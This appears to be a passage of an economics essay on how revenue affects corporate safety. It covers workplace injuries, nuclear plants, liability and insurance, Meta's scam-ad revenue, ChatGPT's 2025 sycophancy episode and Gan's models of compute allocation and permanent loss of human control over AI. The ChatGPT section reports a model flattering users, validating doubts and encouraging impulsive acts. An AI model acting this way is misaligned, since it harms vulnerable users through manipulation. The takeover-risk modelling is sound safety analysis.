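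In all three tests, more cash meant fewer injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a large rise in cash flow (one standard deviation) would cut injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. Each test has weaknesses. The two groups of workplaces in the credit crisis test already differed before the crisis began, and the oil evidence came from only 19 companies. But unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced the same result three times.

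Injuries also seem to have been expensive for the owners. A company's market value fell by 6.1 percent for each standard deviation rise in its injury rate. Companies short of cash were therefore probably cutting safety spending that would have paid for itself. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety (2023)* similarly reports that workplaces become less safe when lenders put pressure on a company that has broken the terms of a loan. An older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, but its sample was small and it counted violations rather than injuries.

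Managers may not spend money on safety even when they have it. In 2005, when BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. American investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from mining. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, combined three decades of world prices for 16 metals with the safety records of American mines. A mine has almost no influence over the world price of its metal, so a price rise gives it a windfall. A 10 percent price rise brought about 1.5 percent more injuries per full-time worker and 1.3 percent more violations of safety rules, whereas injuries should have fallen if cash were all that mattered. Violations that inspectors attributed to negligence or wilful conduct also rose.

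Charles and colleagues attribute this to lost production, since each hour spent on training or maintenance gives up more valuable output when the metal's price is higher. To separate this effect from the effect of having more cash, they looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. When the price of one metal rose, injuries fell at the company's mines for other metals, which could receive some of the extra cash but whose managers had no new incentive to speed up production.

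Revenue can therefore help and harm safety at the same time. An AI company that is selling all the computing power it can get is like the mine whose own metal has risen in price. Money from an investor or profit from an unrelated business is more like the cash that reaches a sister mine.

These studies provide much less evidence about disasters. The average airline in Rose's sample had a fatal accident about once every six years, so Rose mainly used a count of fatal and non-fatal accidents combined. Most workplace injuries are sprains, bruises and cuts. They happen every year, so managers can learn what prevents them, and they happen to employees, who can demand higher pay for dangerous work. A rare accident that mainly hurts strangers creates neither that chance to learn nor that pressure on wages.

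### Reactors that earn only when they run

Nuclear power is closer to the case of a rare disaster, and it more directly tests the effect of the value at stake. For decades, regulators set American utilities' prices to cover their costs, so an idle reactor cost its owner relatively little. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to earn their revenue in competitive markets. These companies lose revenue every day a reactor is idle.

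Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that regulated utilities kept, before and after the sales. The sold plants had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Because these events are rare, the estimates are imprecise, and Hausman cautiously concludes that safety at the sold plants, if anything, improved.

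The plants also produced 10 percent more electricity, according to an estimate by Davis and Wolfram cited in *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019). The increase brought in about $2.5 billion of extra revenue, only 14 percent of which went to higher costs. Hausman thinks the two improvements had the same cause. A running reactor earned its owner a large profit, so the owner had good reason to prevent the faults that shut it down.

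Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, later corrected what they saw as errors in the method and data behind the safety result and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. There is still little support for the original fear that profit-seeking owners would make the plants more dangerous, but the claim that safety improved is now much less secure.

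Benson's own results are another reason for caution. Market reforms were associated with large gains in reactor reliability in the United States and Canada, but with modest gains or none elsewhere in the world. Reliability is different from safety, but the profit motive is evidently not enough on its own.

Safety can protect a seller's own profits when a regulator has the power to close its plant, a condition Hausman regards as essential. This power also partly avoids the judgment-proof problem, in which an owner can't pay for all the damage a disaster causes. A forced shutdown costs the owner money when signs of danger appear, long before any disaster, and in amounts it can afford. Hausman warns that the incentive may fail at a plant that is about to close anyway, because its owner has few future profits left to protect.

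Nobody can tell from these data whether the sales changed the risk of a meltdown. If each reactor had one chance in 10,000 of a severe accident each year, fifty reactors would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one such accident in ten years. If new owners made them ten times as dangerous, the chance of no accident would still be about 60 percent. Hausman therefore has to assume that fires and malfunctions rise and fall with the risk of disaster. That is plausible for faults that could grow into a meltdown, but less so for dangers that don't cause minor incidents first.

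### An AI provider and the firms that build on its model

Airlines, mines and power companies run their own dangerous equipment, but AI developers often sell access to a model that other firms build into their products. One company may therefore suffer for an accident that another could have prevented more cheaply. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this arrangement mathematically. One example is competing travel agencies that use the same AI model to answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but, in the basic version of the mathematical model, the AI provider's does not.

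The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Each company tries to maximise its profit and looks ahead to the later steps, so the provider knows that a safer model will be worth more to the firms when they bargain.

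Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how much the firm loses through imperfect training. N is the effective amount of safety training data, which combines the firm's own data, k, with the provider's data, n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data help less with a firm's particular task. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as training grows.

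Safety becomes expensive quickly under this formula. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much effective data to halve its accident rate and a hundred times as much to cut it by nine-tenths. In the value-at-stake example, every cut of nine-tenths cost the same $230 million. This weakens the argument that a more valuable seller will be safer. With β at 0.5, a firm that does its own training and faces twice the penalty for accidents will do 59 percent more training, but its accident rate will fall by only 21 percent. In the earlier example, doubling the stakes halved the risk.

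The provider may invest too little because it pays the whole cost of its safety training and collects only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a subscription, it can claim half of the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms add training of their own, the provider will do only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would pay it to do more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already decided how much to do.

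This shortfall does not always make the products less safe. In Tsoy's model, the firms make up for it with extra training, so the main result is waste, because each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Safety suffers when only the provider does any training. Competition encourages each firm to invest in safety to gain an advantage over its rivals, but it also reduces the profits that make the investment worthwhile.

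Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors, which are common enough to fall predictably as training data grow. Harm to outsiders affects the firm's choice only if it leads to a fine or a loss of reputation, so the firm ignores any such harm that nobody will trace to it. The model also has a single provider, and Tsoy does not test it against data from real companies. It is most useful for understanding chatbots that give toxic or mistaken answers, where the seller's interest in safety is probably strongest anyway.

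### Liability and insurance as remedies

For these smaller harms, the law can make safety more profitable fairly easily. Larger fines raise *b* in Tsoy's formula, and firms respond by investing more in safety. In the model, minimum standards also raise safety or leave it unchanged, although very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which real regulators don't achieve.

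Harm greater than the company's assets requires another remedy, most obviously compulsory insurance. In the value-at-stake example, the law could require the company to insure the $900 billion of harm to outsiders. Suppose the insurer can see how careful the company is and charges exactly the expected loss. If the company spends $230 million on safety, the premium is $900 million. If it spends $460 million, the premium falls to $90 million. The extra $230 million of safety spending saves $810 million in premiums, so a selfish owner chooses the level that is best for society.

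The result depends on the insurer adjusting the premium to the company's conduct. If the insurer charges the same price whatever the company does, spending stays at $230 million. If the policy also repays the owners for their lost business, they have no financial reason to spend anything. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

Trout argues that insurers can overcome moral hazard through inspections, deductibles, safety conditions and refusal to cover reckless clients. But critics have documented failures in which some insurers set prices too low to win business and others encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Trout concludes that insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, since customers already punish a seller for ordinary defects. For AI, Trout proposes that the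 law require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and has an interest in such a law, although the company did not fund the research.

The United States has run a version of this system for nuclear power since 1957. According to the NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, the Price-Anderson Act limited the industry's liability for an accident and guaranteed compensation up to that limit. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* described two layers of cover. Each owner bought $375 million of private insurance, at an average premium of $830,000 a year. If an accident cost more than that, the owners of other plants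 had to contribute up to $111.9 million each.

The first layer gave owners little reason to be careful, because their premiums did not fall when they invested in limiting the harm from a meltdown. The second layer may work better. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) found in *Preparing for the Improbable* that larger payments after an accident would give reactor owners more reason to install safety systems quickly.

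Neither layer comes close to the cost of the worst accidents. With about 100 reactors contributing, the two together would provide roughly $11.5 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid for anything beyond that. Insurers also cannot lose more than they own. If the company in the example had to buy $11.5 billion of cover, its most profitable level of safety spending would rise by only about $11 million, even if the premium tracked its risk perfectly. Society would want it to add $230 million.

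## When a safety measure reduces sales

Airlines and reactor owners earn nothing from an accident, so their safety costs are mostly what they spend on safeguards. Other sellers earn money from the harmful use. A casino profits from addicted gamblers, and an advertising platform profits from swindlers who buy ads. For these sellers, every safeguard that works turns away a paying customer, so they lose sales on top of what they pay for staff and software.

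### The stopping rule

Suppose that a platform's software estimates the probability p that an advertiser is a fraudster. Banning the advertiser costs the platform revenue of r. Keeping a fraudster costs it f, which covers fines, compensation and the business of users and honest advertisers who leave in disgust. A platform that cares only about profit will ban the advertiser when p·f is greater than r, or

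p > r/f

Suppose each advertiser on a platform spends $100. If keeping a fraudster would cost the platform $200, it will ban any advertiser who is more than 50 percent likely to be one. If the cost is $105, it will wait until it is about 95 percent sure. If the cost is less than $100, it will never ban anyone, however obvious the fraud.

The best threshold for society is usually lower. If the fraudster would take $300 from victims, and banning an honest advertiser would destroy $100 of value, a ban does more good than harm once p exceeds 25 percent. The law would have to raise f to $400 to make the platform choose that threshold. If regulators caught only one fraudster in ten, and fines were the platform's only cost, each fine would have to be $4,000.

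The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. A fine for each harmful ad gives the platform a reason to remove the next one, but a single large fine for a poor overall record may give it almost no reason to, because it will pay about the same amount whether or not it bans one more advertiser.

### Scam advertising at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising. In November 2025 Reuters began publishing stories, since reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, based on internal Meta documents about scam ads. Employees in finance, lobbying, engineering and safety wrote the documents over about four years. Meta has not called the documents fake, but its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they gave a selective and distorted view.

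In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud a day. Those ads brought in about $7 billion a year, or about an eighth of a cent each time one was shown.

Stone called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. The Media Leader later reported a Meta executive's estimate that "real scams" might have supplied 3 to 4 percent of 2024 revenue, which would still be $5 billion to $7 billion.

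Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Likely fraudsters below that threshold could stay, but from 2024 they had to pay more to win the auctions for ad space. This "penalty bid" works like a tax on probable fraud, except that the platform keeps the proceeds. Stone said that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total ad revenue, so Meta apparently did not profit from it overall. But a higher price drives out only the scammers who cannot afford it, and those who take the most from each victim can probably afford the most.

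Meta also tolerated more violations from large advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed open with more than 500 strikes. One Chinese company on Meta's list of its 200 largest advertisers broke the rules on deceptive practices in more than half of its ads. Meta raised the prices it charged the company and later cut it off.

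### Fines and the revenue guardrail

According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads of "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. Elsewhere, staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, which these ads would earn in about 52 days. According to the same November document, the revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement, and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

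Even if Meta paid $1 billion in fines every year, that would be only about $14 for each $100 it earned from these ads. Under the stopping rule, a company that faced no other costs would never ban a fraudster. Meta does ban them, so it presumably also expects scams to drive away some users and honest advertisers. Meta itself argues this in *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025). The rule would predict the 95 percent threshold if fraud cost Meta slightly more than it brought in, although Meta may also have chosen that threshold to protect honest businesses from mistaken bans.

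Meta's priorities in 2022 fit this explanation. The company told staff to focus on scammers who posed as celebrities or major brands, because these impersonations upset advertisers and public figures and could reduce revenue. It classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem. Meta was already policing the fraud that hurt its own business, as one would expect where safety protects the seller's profits.

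In the first half of 2025 Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, according to a February document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it equaled 4 percent of what Meta earned in six months from the ads with higher legal risk. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake also counted toward the limit. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

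Meta's targets partly support his reply. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. The first cut is nearly 19 times as large as the $135 million guardrail, so Meta could meet the target within the guardrail only if honest advertisers replaced most of the lost revenue. In an auction they might, since the next bidder takes the banned advertiser's place and the platform loses only the difference between the two prices. The team could therefore remove much more than $135 million of scam ads before reaching the guardrail. It would still have to stop there, regardless of how much fraud remained.

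Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone complained. The fall in user reports is too large to dismiss easily, but people also report less when they think reporting is useless. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week about fraudsters' messages.

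Removal counts are harder to interpret. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. That could mean that Google polices its ads better or that more swindlers try to advertise there. Meta's staff favoured the first explanation. In an April 2025 review of forums where fraudsters trade advice, they concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google.

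### The pause in China

China blocks its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to foreigners. These companies spent $18.4 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that 19 percent of its revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and it set up a special team to deal with the problem. In the second half of the year the team cut that share to 9 percent.

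The team then had to stop because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive), according to a document from late 2024. Meta disbanded the team, shelved other measures that had worked in tests and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By the middle of 2025, banned ads made up about 16 percent of revenue from China. At 2024 sales, the difference between 9 and 16 percent is about $1.3 billion a year.

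Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had asked for. Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that he told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Meta restored the freeze on new agencies in late 2024, after finding that half the advertising from newly verified agencies broke its rules.

Stone's account could be true of Zuckerberg's instructions, but it fits poorly with what managers wrote in February 2025. They had dropped the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from the rest of the world and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm steady. Stone later said this let Meta concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, Lazarus (2025) quotes Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's work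 against bad advertisers, as saying there were ways to bring the rates down. Leathern had left years before these events, so his remarks are an expert's opinion of the documents, not new evidence about who decided what.

### Identity checks and the Taiwanese fine

A more thorough remedy was to verify every advertiser's identity. In Taiwan, Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Staff estimated that worldwide verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and reduce advertising revenue by up to 4.8 percent of Meta's total revenue, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. They thought Meta could introduce it in any country within six weeks. According to documents that Reuters described on December 31, 2025, Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. Stone replied that verification was "not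 a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

Taiwan required Meta to verify its advertisers, and regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. If an ad earns Meta an eighth of a cent per showing, it would need roughly 140 million showings to earn that much, about six for every person in Taiwan. Meta's staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than the company's entire profit there, and that leaving the market would be cheaper. Meta quickly verified its advertisers. The law changed the company's conduct a great deal, though Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

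The effect on fraud is less certain. Taiwan's digital ministry said investment scam ads fell by 96 percent and impersonation scam ads by 94 percent. Meta's tests in markets with compulsory verification found immediate drops of up to 29 percent in scam ads. The ministry's figures cover particular kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also built a system for scanning ads and a website for reporting them.

When Meta could not show an unverified ad in Taiwan, its software showed it more often in the advertiser's other target countries. This recovered much of the lost revenue but also moved part of the harm abroad, as staff recognised. A penalty in one country can therefore make a global seller comply there while leaving people elsewhere worse off.

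Meta found a cheaper way to lower its expected penalty in Japan. Officials there judged the scam problem by searching Meta's public database of ads. Staff worked out which words and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They wrote that the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone said this wasn't misleading, because the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. Each deletion did protect some users, but the method also removed scams from the sample that regulators used to judge the rest of Meta's ads. Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta had feared.

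In 2026 Meta voluntarily moved much closer to verifying all its advertisers. Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would supply 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Verified advertisers had supplied 55 percent in 2024. Meta may have found that verification cost less than it had feared, or begun to expect larger penalties. Staff had already estimated that laws making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, nearly as much as verifying every advertiser.

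### Later legal action

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, a law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and that the risk stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the finding and can still contest it.

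The largest possible fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at more than $200 billion, so the maximum is over $12 billion, at least twelve times what staff had expected Meta to pay. That is also more than Meta earns worldwide in a year from the ads with clear signs of fraud. But Meta has been running such ads for several years, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

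American cases have moved slowly. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, after suits by a consumer group and a California county earlier that year. Simon (2026) reported in September that the two sides were still arguing over dismissal and evidence in a case the US Virgin Islands brought in December 2025. Victims have had trouble too. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, one judge refused to let Meta rely on the law that usually protects internet companies from liability for other people's content, but later dismissed the case because federal securities law took precedence.

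Meta has faced far larger penalties over matters other than scam ads. Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads* reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a case about misleading consumers on privacy, and that in August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children. A company that foresaw these payments would no longer assume that its legal risk is limited to $1 billion.

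### ChatGPT's excessive agreeableness

OpenAI had a less direct reason to tolerate a harmful feature. In 2025 it sold subscriptions to ChatGPT, so a longer conversation brought in no extra money and used more computing power. But people who return every day are more likely to pay, and OpenAI needed both customers and investors. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the rate at which people came back had become an important measure by April 2025.

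That month OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that steer the model's training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

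The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before launches, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results. It released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users had publicly mocked the flattery. The company admitted that the release was the wrong decision.

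OpenAI went back to its March version, even though Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The most embarrassing behaviour therefore disappeared within days, but a milder form remained until August.

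The milder form may have done serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, and reporters cannot count the people the chatbot helped.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so the result does not prove that heavy use was the cause. The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. OpenAI introduced break reminders only months later, after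 reports of severe harm.

### Growth targets after the safer model

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusional ideas. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

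The evidence for this account is more mixed than in Meta's case. Some comes from OpenAI and some from employees who spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

| Claim | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| User ratings probably made the April model more sycophantic | OpenAI's published account |
| Expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI launched because test users liked the model | OpenAI's published account |
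| Test users were more likely to come back every day | Four employees |
| Staff discussed the flattery in a dedicated chat channel before the launch | Three employees |
| Turley declared a Code Orange and said that the safer version was not connecting | Four employees with access to the company's chat system |

OpenAI states that it looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a new version on users, which is consistent with the employees' claim about daily returns. But its published account does not give return rates as a reason for the April launch, and nobody has published evidence that the company knowingly chose a harmful model to keep people talking. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI tracked whether users returned because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

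The October goal does not prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards either, since a company can also gain users by making its product faster or more accurate. Altman did announce that month that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, saying OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. He said customers could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

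### Consent from the growth side

At both companies, safety staff seem to have needed the agreement of people responsible for growth. The clearest example is from Meta, where in May 2025 staff sampled 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had produced $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The safety staff proposed closing only the worst accounts, which produced $2.8 million of the monthly total, and even then they wanted to check that the ad growth staff would not object. Stone said that the numbers were not final and that Meta eventually removed many dozens of accounts.

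Under the 0.15 percent guardrail, the safety staff had this consent in advance, up to a fixed amount. The pause in China apparently came from executives responsible for both safety and revenue. In Taiwan, the safety staff did not need a favour from their colleagues, because the fine had made verification the more profitable choice.

The condition holds only partly at OpenAI. Tests for misuse by malicious users could already block a launch in April 2025, so the safety staff had a veto over some dangers. The testers who disliked the model's manner could only advise, and the researchers who wanted break reminders depended on the product team to build them. OpenAI's published account does not name who made the April decision, though Turley was overseeing the update. GPT-5 is evidence against a strict version of the condition, because OpenAI released a less flattering model that some customers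 liked less. Its managers may have accepted that loss, or may not have known how large it would be until October.

After the April failure, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception and sycophancy could block a launch even when users liked the model. Such a veto lets safety staff reject a bad version but gives them no say over a target of 5 percent more daily users, which influences the versions the product team builds.

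## Revenue that also pays for more capable models

Unlike a tobacco company, whose sales pay for more of the same cigarettes, an AI company also uses its revenue to build its next model, which will probably be more capable and more dangerous than the current one. Its safety work therefore has to keep up with a hazard that the same revenue increases. Whether the safety work keeps up depends largely on how the company divides its compute.

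### One stock of chips, three uses

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models a frontier lab that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research:

i + x + s = 1

Compute is split among serving customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s), so raising s means lowering i or x. At what Gan calls full speed, 45 percent goes to serving customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

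The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Better models speed up research, so by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the share for capability research would lengthen it by only 4.1 months, because returns to compute diminish and the lab's stock of chips doubles every six months.

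The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

- h(F) is the danger per month of having a model of capability F, since each month brings new chances for it to go wrong.
- k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and dF/dt is the speed at which the lab takes those steps.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains despite it. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

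At the 5 percent share, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard by 64 percent.

Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new model arrives, but it also means the lab spends more months with each dangerous model. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra months raise it. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing down somewhat would raise the overall risk.

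### What four times the compute would do

Gan's model takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't include sales, but its equations allow a rough estimate of the effect of extra revenue. Suppose higher sales gave the lab four times as many chips at every date, and it kept all three shares of compute constant. Capability research would then be twice as fast at any given date and level of capability, and the takeoff period would last about 11 months. In Gan's baseline, safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so the lab would reach each level of capability with less safety knowledge. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 percent to about 87 percent.

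That assumption may be too pessimistic about safety research. In Gan's formula, quadrupling the share of compute used for safety makes learning 50 percent faster. If quadrupling the amount of safety compute had the same effect, growth at a constant safety share would barely change the chance of catastrophe, which would be about 73 percent.

### Who should give up the compute

A lab can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. To compare the two, Gan imagines a regulator who wants to reduce risk as much as possible while limiting what customers lose. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, and lets no level of capability arrive more than a year late.

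If the extra compute for safety research comes from the customers' share, new models arrive on time but the lab has less compute to sell. Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent and cutting the customers' share to 35.2 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. The chance falls to 51 percent if the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces this to 5 percent by the time F reaches one half. Doing more safety research early works better because the knowledge protects against nearly all the later danger, and because customers lose less while chips are few and models are weak. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the same approach would lower it to 14 percent.

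Taking safety compute from capability research reduces the hazard by about 25 percent more per unit than taking it from customers, because it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow. However, it delays the finished model, so the chips used for capability research become free later. If those chips could go straight to serving customers, the delay would deprive customers of a lot of compute, and taking the safety compute from customers now would sacrifice less. If the lab had built the chips for training and couldn't easily use them to serve customers, the delay would matter little, and the lab should take safety compute from capability research too.

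The dividing line is 63.5 percent. If customers would receive more than that share of the lab's compute after the takeoff period, they are the cheaper source. Otherwise capability research is cheaper. The threshold moves a good deal with Gan's assumptions:

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
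| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 75.2% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| The value of extra services to customers falls off much faster | 239.9% |
| The value of extra services to customers falls off more slowly | 42.9% |
| Customers may give up 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
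| The takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 60.9% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that capability research is the cheaper source however many chips customers could use later.

Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research. Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, the threshold exceeds the highest share customers could receive. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, though not all of that is research. Gan also notes that Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and reports more demand than it can serve, so it seems to turn away sales to keep chips for research.

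Following this advice wouldn't reduce Anthropic's current sales, since customers would keep their chips. Anthropic would lose revenue later if a rival released a better model first. Gan's model measures lost services, not lost revenue, so it can't be used to estimate the size of that loss.

It also matters whether safety research makes models more capable, as training on human feedback did. Gan considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In the main case, not knowing how productive the research is raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points, while not knowing whether it also advances capability can raise that chance by 5.9 points.

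### Three labs in a race

That regulator has only one lab to control. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three labs that compete for a commercial prize. Each lab keeps 5 percent of its compute in safety research and chooses how much to put into capability research. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

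A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each lab bears only a third of the hazard it creates. The much larger second term comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

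If one rule set the same research share for all three labs, no lab could gain on another by hurrying, and the labs together would take the whole hazard into account. They would then accept another month of delay even if it reduced the hazard by only 0.25 percent.

The racing labs put half their compute into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they put 0.06 percent of compute into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. Few governments would wait that long, and if the common rule may delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

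Gan then raises the safety share of compute at every lab to 25 percent, five times the original level, while the labs keep racing. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the chance is 4.1 percent.

Part of the reason is that the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. But if capability research had stayed at 50 percent, the same equations would still give a chance of about 46 percent, so the faster race undoes only about a quarter of the gain. Most of the gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent remains because 18 months is too short for safety research to catch up, even with five times the share.

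### What the racing model leaves out

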